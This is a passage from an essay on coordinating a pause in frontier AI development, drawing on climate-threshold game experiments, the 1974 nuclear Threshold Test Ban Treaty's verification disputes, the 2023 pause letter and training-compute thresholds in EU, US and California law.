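In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges, all centred on 150. The table compares them with the 2012 results for a known threshold and for the widest range. The second column gives the average cost to a player of holding back one €1 chip when the group would otherwise be only just safe.

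| Threshold | Cost of holding back a €1 chip | Average group total | Players who kept their pledge | Groups sure to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15.05 | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| **145–155** | €1.55 | 153.5 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| **140–160** | €0.80 | 117.4 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| **135–165** | €0.55 | 112.9 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| **100–200** | €0.20 | 77.2 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

The groups succeeded or failed as the theory predicted on each side of the dividing line. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that were not completely safe still had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Ten people cannot split 155 chips evenly, so the groups did this without an obvious fair share to settle on.

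The failure at 140–160 is more surprising, because holding back an expensive chip gained a player only €0.20 on average. If everyone had given 16 chips, each player would have finished with €12 for certain. Yet every group fell short of 140 (one reached 139), so catastrophe was certain for all of them.

These were students playing once for small sums, with only ten groups in each version. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a later experiment in which players could respond to one another over ten rounds. The 240 participants, recruited at the University of Western Australia, played in groups of six. Each had $40 and could give $0, $2 or $4 in each round, after which they saw what everyone else had given. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, the players lost 90% of what they had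 left.

Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. The table shows the total that would have been best for each group as a whole, given its latest information, and the total the groups gave.

| What players knew | Best total | Average total | Groups reaching $120 |
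|---|---|---|---|
| **$120** | $120 | $119 | 90% |
| **$0–240** | $107 | $101 | 30% |
| **$0–240, then $84–156** | $156 | $109 | 40% |
| **$0–240, then $108–132** | $132 | $124 | 70% |

The wide warning barely changed how much people contributed. Groups that got the narrow warning contributed significantly more in the second half of the game than groups that got no warning. They also reached $120 more often (70% of groups, compared with 30%), but with only ten groups in each version, that difference could be due to chance. Only 20% of the narrow-warning groups reached $132, the amount needed to be completely safe, which would have cost each person $22.

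The groups that never got a warning did better than Barrett and Dannenberg's results would suggest, so repeated play may make uncertainty less damaging. They gave nearly as much as was best for the group, and far more than the $11 that Hurlstone and colleagues predicted for self-interested players. The range was so wide that it was not worth aiming for $120. Contributions in these groups fell in the later rounds, however, so good behaviour early in an agreement might not last. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

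### A danger line and an agreed line

All these thresholds were danger lines, the points where catastrophe begins. Parties negotiating over AI would choose an agreed line, the point where they promise to stop. They can define that line exactly without knowing where the danger line is, but crossing it does a party no harm unless somebody responds.

Governments have agreed to a 2°C limit on global warming, which resembles a danger line. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, they attributed it to "the scientific view". But as Hurlstone and colleagues point out, scientists had not established that danger begins at 2°C, and a year later negotiators were discussing 1.5°C. Barrett and Dannenberg argued that negotiators wanted scientists to supply the number because one chosen by politicians would not be credible. The cuts that countries then pledged were too small to meet the limit.

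The players could also agree on a line by proposing targets to one another. When the threshold was between 140 and 160, 69% proposed exactly 160, the lowest round number that was sure to be safe. An equal share of that target was 16 chips, which 64% of players pledged but only 33% gave. Schelling would have expected people to settle on a target like this, but it did not hold when nobody could punish a player for falling short.

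Barrett jokingly suggested that a doomsday machine would solve the climate problem if it set off a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a chosen level. A treaty can work similarly with a milder penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that didn't join. If a country loses more from the restrictions than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects others to join.

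The game's payoffs show roughly how large a penalty would have to be. In the 140–160 version, a player whose partners all give 16 chips can gain at most €1.20 on average by cheating. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, any fine above €2.40 would make cheating unprofitable on average. In the 100–200 version, a player whose partners all give 20 can gain €8, so the fine would have to exceed €16 at the same detection rate. Nobody has tested these fines on players, but the calculation suggests that an agreed line can work without anyone knowing the danger line, though the parties have to rely more on inspections and penalties when they know less about the danger.

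### What carries over to AI

Barrett and Dannenberg thought their results applied to other dangerous thresholds, such as the amount of space debris that would make an orbit unusable. They did not discuss AI, so applying the results to it is an inference, and AI development differs in several ways from the situation they studied.

There are far fewer frontier developers than countries, which should help. Barrett found that countries facing an unknown threshold are more likely to coordinate if there are few of them. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that if avoiding a threshold depends on each large emitter, such as China and the United States, each has a reason to act when it is confident that enough others will. Small groups are also less likely to include a cheat. In the versions with a known threshold, two students in 200 gave much less than they had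 pledged. At that rate, the chance of including at least one such person is about 10% for a group of ten and 2% for a pair.

But a single cheat could do more damage in AI than in these experiments. If one student gave slightly too few chips, the other nine could in principle make up the difference. If the danger comes from the most advanced AI system anyone has built, developers that hold back cannot compensate for one that does not.

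The students also gained nothing by crossing the line except the money they saved on chips, whereas the first AI developer past a line might gain a market or a military advantage. If holding back a chip had saved a student €5 instead of €1, cooperation would have needed a range no wider than about three chips.

A larger loss has the opposite effect. The students stood to lose €15, 15 times the price of an expensive chip. If they had stood to lose at least €95, holding back chips would not have paid even in the widest range. An AI catastrophe could well be that large a loss relative to a developer's gain from one more step. But developers would suffer only part of the harm, and the range of uncertainty might be much wider.

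Unlike the students, AI developers also don't all have the same information. Every student knew the true range of the threshold, and the spinning wheel gave nobody an advantage. Each developer has private evidence about how dangerous its models are, and can hide its progress from rivals. It may believe, or pretend to believe, that the line is further away than its rivals think.

Developers are also unequal. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment with a known threshold in which software made three players in each group contribute the maximum for three rounds while the other three contributed nothing, which left the first three poorer. The unequal pattern continued when the players could choose for themselves. Groups did much better if they could make pledges, because the richer players promised to catch up and the poorer ones trusted them. An AI leader and a follower might need a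 similar bargain, but they would have less reason to trust each other's pledges if they did not know where the danger began.

### Driving in fog

The mathematician Olle Häggström has compared the AI race to driving in fog near a precipice. The image also gave an April 2026 talk its title, and Häggström posted the recording in *The fog is thick*. In response to Amodei's call for pacing, Häggström imagined a car travelling at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, with a driver who can hardly see and doesn't know where the edge is. He likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop. After Amodei said how long a delay Anthropic would adopt on its own, Häggström changed the 50 km/h to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

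This is good advice for a single driver who has little to gain by going on. It also matches the best choice for a whole group in Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, which was to give all 200 chips and remove the risk entirely. But the experiments suggest why rivals might not follow it. If several cars are chained together, a driver who brakes bears the whole loss from braking, and the others may drag the car over anyway. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, unconditionally. This moral argument does not depend on the company gaining anything by stopping.

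Slowing down is more useful if the location of the danger line might become known in time to stop before reaching it. Barrett was cautious about relying on warnings of climate tipping points, because they can be wrong and tend to come when stopping has already become expensive. Hurlstone and colleagues' results suggest that a warning also has to be precise. People gave more when the warning placed the threshold within 10% of its expected value, but not when it gave a range of 30%.

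News about AI can change where people think the danger line is without making them any more certain. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Häggström (2026) then wrote in *Crunch time is now more than ever* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, seemed much nearer than people had believed. Such news makes stopping more urgent, but if the danger line could still be almost anywhere ahead, each rival can still tell itself that going slightly further adds very little risk.

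## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. This is the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, or roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries agreed on this limit without agreeing on where the danger began. Both governments said they kept to it from 1976, but they spent years arguing over whether the Soviet Union had, and the treaty didn't enter into force until December 1990.

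### How the two sides chose the number

Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegations wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank. Soviet weapons agencies had wanted a separate quota for each yield, with one or two tests above 1,000 kilotons, three or four at 500, and so on for smaller yields. The Americans would not discuss figures, and this scheme would have needed stricter monitoring than the Soviet government would accept. A single limit was easier to monitor, though by Schelling's reasoning a ban on all tests would have been even more conspicuous.

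Accounts of how the leaders chose the limit differ. Timerbaev heard from a former aide to Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, that the US military wanted 600 kilotons, that Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister settled on 200, and that Nixon then asked for 150. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon first proposed 100, but the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Neither account describes anyone working out which tests were dangerous. Van der Vink and Paine think Washington most likely chose 150 because it barely affected the American weapons programme. The United States could no longer set off its largest bombs in Nevada anyway, because they caused damage in Las Vegas.

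The limit also did not apply until 31 March 1976, which gave both sides time to test their next generation of warheads above it. American prototypes had roughly two to seven times the permitted yield. An AI developer with advance notice of a limit on training could likewise rush to complete its largest run before the limit took effect.

Nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals, were another way round the limit, because nobody can distinguish them from weapons tests. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to each of these explosions and let foreign observers attend the largest ones. The treaty took a year and a half to negotiate.

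### From shaking ground to kilotons

Seismic stations all over the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion, so neither side could hide one. Estimating its size was harder. American analysts first calculated a magnitude, *m*, from P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior and usually arrive first. The formula is

*m* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *C*,

where *A* is the size of the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, *T* is the duration of one cycle of the wave, and *C* corrects for distance. They then converted the magnitude into a yield, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size. The government's version was classified, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, gave one for large explosions in Nevada:

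log₁₀(*Y*) = 1.25*m* − 4.95,

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. For a magnitude of 5.7, the right-hand side is 2.175, and 10 to that power is about 150 kilotons. For a magnitude of 5.8, the yield is about 200. An error of only 0.1 in the magnitude therefore changes the estimated yield by a third.

Differences in rock can cause much larger errors than that. The Nevada site lies above hot, possibly partly molten rock that absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them strongly. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, 1988) explains that the same bomb therefore looks much bigger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. The Americans had already seen this effect in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula put it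 at 300 kilotons.

Analysts therefore had to subtract a correction from Soviet magnitudes before converting them to yields, and much of the dispute was about its size. Evernden and Marsh put the correction at about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk, using two independent methods. One compared P waves with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and largely avoid the hot rock. The other used the P waves' travel times, because rock that weakens them also delays them. The US government made no correction until 1977, when it adopted 0.2.

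The largest Soviet tests had magnitudes of about 5.8 just after the limit took effect and about 6.2 a few years later. Evernden and Marsh's formula gives these yields:

| Correction | Yield at magnitude 5.8 | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 200 kilotons | 631 kilotons |
| **0.2 (official from 1977)** | 112 kilotons | 355 kilotons |
| **0.45 (Evernden and Marsh)** | 55 kilotons | 173 kilotons |

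The two corrections differ by only a quarter of a magnitude unit, but the official one doubles the estimated yield.

### The accusations

When the limit took effect, the US Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed correcting. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This caution reduced the chance of missing a breach but increased the chance of mistaking a legal test for one.

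In a January 1984 message to Congress, President Reagan wrote that the Soviet Union "is likely to have violated" the limit. Estimates of a single explosion's yield could differ widely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* put the Soviet test of 14 September 1980 at 320 to 640 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment later printed a calculation by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues that put it at 150 kilotons.

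The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) made a more careful case for the accusation. Most of the suspicious tests took place in one area, so the same correction applied to all of them. Whatever the size of that correction, the tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as the earlier ones. If the earlier tests were at the limit, the later ones must have been at 300 kilotons or more. For the later tests to be legal, the Soviets must have used less than half their allowance for almost three years, which the Heritage Foundation found hard to believe.

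Comparing tests this way was reasonable, but nobody knew that the Soviets had started at the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that testing at the Kazakh site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. It also mentioned speculation that the Soviets had moved their large tests there from the Arctic.

Individual readings also varied at random. Officials described the uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons could therefore be as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine objected that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of reading 150 or lower, and that a cheat could not count on getting a low reading. With this much random error, a 200-kiloton test would read below 150 about one time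 in five, and the chance that five such tests would all do so is less than one in 2,000.

About half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would have estimates above the limit, so a single high estimate was weak evidence of a violation. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many seemed to exceed the limit.

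An error in the correction is more damaging than random error because it shifts every reading in the same direction. It can make an honest country appear to cheat repeatedly, and more readings of the same kind will not reveal it. In the earlier calculation for developers A and B, such an error would mean a high rate of false alarms, which gives an honest party less reason to stay honest.

### Calibration and the joint tests

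As a remedy, the treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other geological data about its test sites and the yields of two explosions in each distinct area, so that analysts could adjust their formulas for the local rock. But the two sides would exchange the data only when they ratified the treaty, and the Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. They exchanged the data in June 1988, 12 years after the limit took effect.

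The Heritage Foundation had objected that the Soviets could supply false yields, which would make all their other tests look smaller. An independent measurement would solve that problem. The Reagan administration favoured CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield.

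The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the point where the cable is being crushed would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method also required foreign staff at every test and could not be used on secret ones. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods would be about as accurate once the Americans had calibrated them for the Soviet site.

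Moscow at first rejected on-site measurement but became more open under Mikhail Gorbachev. Thomas Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, recalls that a Soviet physicist offered in October 1985 to let foreigners set up seismometers around the Semipalatinsk site. In May 1986, the group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed on three stations.

Soviet and American weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the governments decided to try the rival methods on two nuclear explosions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how Soviet specialists went to Nevada for the first, on 17 August 1988, and Americans to Semipalatinsk for the second in September.

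Washington's preferred method, CORRTEX, reportedly measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which indicated an American violation. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department said the test conformed to the limit. Van der Vink and Paine pointed out that CORRTEX had still performed within its stated margin of error. The United States refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion, although van der Vink and Paine say Moscow had given permission.

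Even with their own correction, Evernden and Marsh had estimated that the five largest Soviet tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected small errors in the method and thought the Soviets would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Sykes later adjusted the magnitudes of explosions with announced yields around the world to match one part of the Soviet site. The resulting formula, *m* = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀(*Y*), converts a magnitude of 6.2 into almost exactly 150 kilotons, which puts the largest Soviet tests right at the limit.

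The two governments agreed on a new protocol in June 1990 that used both methods. Each side could take seismic and on-site measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and inspect the sites of those above 35 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

### Whether the dispute was technical or political

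Van der Vink and Paine argued that opponents of a complete test ban had exaggerated the technical problems to delay it. The institutions that judged whether the United States could verify a treaty opposed further limits. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post at the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because time spent on it would postpone a complete ban. *Lies that stopped a test ban* (1988) went further, asserting that the accusations of cheating "were known to be false when first made."

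The Heritage Foundation presented verification as the treaty's fundamental problem, but it also argued that the treaty would harm American security even if inspectors could verify compliance, because the United States needed to test larger warheads. This illustrates the warning in Krass's book that arguments about verification are often about whether people want the agreement at all. Supporters of a total ban also had reasons to leave the treaty unratified. President Carter withdrew it from the Senate to pursue such a ban instead.

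The technical problem was real, since the Americans had no independently measured explosion at the Soviet site until 1988. But it cannot explain why official confidence fell while the science improved. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because they thought a breach small enough to escape notice would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration had better methods available but still found verification inadequate. The Office of Technology Assessment described verification as "political as well as technical", because people must decide how much risk of cheating to accept.

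### The comparison with training AI

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Yield is one such measurement, and every large nuclear test shakes the ground on other continents. Training a model can leave no public signal. A data centre's buildings and power supply may be visible, but they do not reveal what its chips are computing, which is one reason for proposals to inspect data centres. AI rivals might therefore need from the start the kind of access that the Americans and Soviets took 14 years to arrange.

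They may also be less willing to grant it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts similar difficulties with protecting secrets and monitoring equipment that has civilian uses, but also that states will accept a smaller verification burden for AI as long as they give its dangers a low priority.

The Americans and Soviets could sign first and improve verification later partly because small breaches gained them little. If developer A's payoff from racing alone were 6.5 instead of 10, inspectors would need to catch only one cheat in five to deter cheating. An AI developer might gain far more by secretly crossing an agreed threshold, which would make signing before anyone can check much riskier.

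It was also easier to measure whether a test exceeded the limit than to justify 150 kilotons as the point where tests became dangerous. Van der Vink and Paine noted that better missile accuracy and better ways of extrapolating from small tests had made large tests less important. Designers could test a weapon's first stage at perhaps 10 to 20 kilotons and scale up from there. Both countries kept developing new warheads and, as far as anyone has shown, stayed within the limit. Similarly, AI developers could stay within a limit on training compute and still build more dangerous models by finding more efficient methods.

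## The 2023 pause letter and limits on training computation

Unlike the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the best-known proposal to pause AI development had no numerical threshold. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, eight days earlier.

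The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange that quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling their existing models and continue other research. They would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter early on, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the text, also signed, and the list eventually grew to 31,810 names. No company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter.

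Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that the 2023 letter did not lead to a pause because no lab could trust the others to follow. That would make the episode a failed stag hunt, in which each lab would have paused if assured that the others would too. But at least one leading developer, Anthropic, might have refused even with firm assurances. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that a pause "made little sense" in 2023.

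### A line nobody could locate

Companies that wanted to comply with the letter would have had trouble telling which training runs to pause. "More powerful than GPT-4" has no obvious test, because a new model might be better at programming and worse at translation. Developers also find out what a model can do only after training it, when it is too late to decide whether to start.

The institute addressed this problem a week later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation, which it called a good proxy for a model's power. It did not suggest a figure, and competitors could not work one out because OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4.

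The companies also had no way to check one another. The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain who would verify it or what evidence they would need. In the earlier calculation for developers A and B, the detection rate *d* would have been close to zero. A company could also have spent the six months buying chips and preparing data, then started a larger run the day the pause ended, without breaking any rule.

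Amodei objected that developers would have had little to do during a pause. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or cheating, so there was little misbehaviour to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026, when he called for pacing, he thought models had become an excellent source of evidence about how AI goes wrong.

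The institute had answered a similar question in 2023 by saying that companies could work out how to proceed more safely while governments set up regulators, auditing and a system for tracking large stocks of computing power. It admitted that all this would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would focus political attention. It also cited the 1970s, when biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments and then agreed on rules at the Asilomar conference in California.

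This is a reasonable reply to Amodei, whose own plan relies on outside evaluators. People could have started training evaluators and arranging their access in 2023, without waiting for more capable models. It is less clear that they could have written good rules so early. One rule from that year, a threshold of 10^26 operations, is already much less effective.

### Counting operations

Training compute is much easier to define than power. When a language model processes a token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. During training, the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total for pretraining is therefore approximately

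6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens).

Meta pretrained Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct total is about 3.3 × 10^24. Counting every parameter would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above a limit of 10^25.

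An auditor can check the answer against the hardware, using the number of chips, their running time and the speed they sustained, which is usually well below the manufacturer's figure. The two estimates draw on different records, so a developer that wanted to understate its total would have to falsify both sets consistently.

### The lines in law

The European Union and California use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and the US government did so for a little over a year. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53.

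| Law | Line | What a developer above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| **US executive order of October 2023** | 10^26 | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
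| **California's SB 53** | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |

Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. This is a small sum for a company preparing a record stock market offering.

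None of these laws requires a halt. A developer that crosses the threshold can keep training if it completes the required tests and paperwork. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies some means of verifying what the companies say about those practices. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

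California may go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for an emergency power to shut models down and a power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These powers would come much closer to a threshold at which developers would have to stop, but they are only proposals.

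The laws also differ in how easily officials can change their thresholds. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament, and can apply the same duties to a model below it. An early version of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general a comparable power, but legislators removed it, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The state's technology department can now recommend changes once a year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

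### Why a fixed line decays

Suppose a developer needs 10^26 operations to train a model with some dangerous ability. Better methods will gradually lower that figure. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from many different tests on a common scale, which let them estimate how much less computation later models needed to do equally well. Their estimate was a gain of about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computation needed after *t* years is

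10^26 / 6^*t*.

This comes to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. In the earlier example, the developer would need 20,000 chips for 145 days at the start. Two years later, it could use about 560 chips for the same period, or all 20,000 for four days. Either run would be much harder for a rival to notice.

The rate is uncertain. Earlier estimates were closer to threefold a year, while a forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argues for a far higher figure, based on how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. The table shows how much computation a developer would need at each rate to match a model trained with 10^26 operations.

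| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| **3 times** | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| **6 times** | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| **60 times** | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Even at the lowest rate, the original line would be about nine times too high after two years.

A company can learn the better methods from its rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas can spread when researchers gossip, change jobs or reconstruct a rival's work from public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other labs soon released their own. Just knowing that something is possible can be enough to make competitors try to copy it.

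A fixed limit on training computation would still slow developers down, but it would not stop them. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold each year and, without a limit, a developer would also use four times as much computation. Its training runs would then become 24 times as effective each year. Under the limit they would become only six times as effective, so a year's progress would take about 21 months. The limit would slow development less if AI were speeding up the search for better methods.

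To hold ability constant, the parties would have to lower the threshold by about five sixths each year at the sixfold rate. Before long it would cover many companies with modest budgets, and inspectors would have to watch all of them. The law firm Orrick raised a similar concern about a fixed threshold in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), warning that cheaper computing and growing investment could take more and more developers past 10^26.

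### Frontier models below 10^26

When the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, every existing model was below it, according to outside estimates. If training efficiency has since improved sixfold a year, a run of that size in December 2026 would achieve as much as a run about 250 times larger using 2023 methods.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability. He considers total training compute a much poorer guide to ability than pretraining loss, though he also has objections to a limit on loss. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many of the models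 had used far less than 10^26, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26, while placing no other restriction on the speed of its research. If this is right, the American threshold would be nearly useless as a stopping point, because rivals could agree not to cross it, honor the agreement, and still race.

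The disclosure also exposes a gap in SB 53. Assuming Kaplan counted operations as the law does, a model could be among the most capable in the world and not be a frontier model in California, so its developer would not have to publish the report that the law requires for each new frontier model. Anthropic may still have the company-wide duties, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it has begun training a single model above 10^26 operations, and Kaplan wrote only that "most" of the 2026 models were below that. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislators anticipated a slightly different problem, that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

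Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 operations, 机器之心 reported. At a sixfold yearly gain, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress, so the new one would soon need replacing too. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the 10^25 threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and help better-funded ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* cites roughly 10^27 operations for leading models. Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, puts most of the 2026 Claude models at no more than a tenth of that, though other companies may well use more.

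The size of that discrepancy is worrying for a rival trying to check an agreement. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders who overestimate compute would accuse an honest developer of cheating, much as American analysts did when they overestimated Soviet nuclear tests.

### Getting more ability from the same total

The six-times formula covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from them takes about six more. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each at ten million tasks. Generating and learning from these attempts would take about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of what it would take to pretrain the same model on 20 trillion tokens.

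The definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't get under the threshold by moving operations out of pretraining. But some operations may add more ability than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. During the same few months, models also began to reason at length before answering, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. On the measure that showed no acceleration, models had only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

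Distillation is harder to account for. A developer trains a large model, the teacher, then trains a smaller one to imitate its answers. The smaller model can be far more capable than the computation used to train it suggests. California's definition covers the original training run and any later changes to the same model, but does not mention the computation used to train a separate teacher. The EU Act's preamble includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which should cover producing the teacher's answers but may not cover training the teacher.

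If every developer had kept to a limit on training computation from the beginning, no model above it would exist to teach smaller ones. Under an agreement signed now, any models already trained above the limit could still do so. The parties would have to decide whether to count a teacher's training computation toward its student's total, and for how many generations of students.

A developer can also improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies together, neither of which counts as training. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole had grown 2.6-fold. The cost of heavy use might limit what people can do with a dangerous model, but a commenter on the *Catch-up algorithmic progress* post conceded that the tasks models do today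 cost very little in absolute terms. If one of those tasks were catastrophic, the price would not be much of an obstacle.

### What chips can reveal

Supporters can accept the weaknesses of compute limits and still prefer them to the alternatives, because a developer can estimate a run's size before it starts, whereas a test of dangerous abilities has to wait until there is a model to test. When California's technology department recommends changes to SB 53, the law directs it to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

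Training compute also depends on specialised chips, which people can count. Barnett (2025) calls control of computing resources a central way to govern AI, and notes proposals to report, monitor and potentially ban training above set thresholds. Drafts of an international treaty include compute limits for similar reasons.

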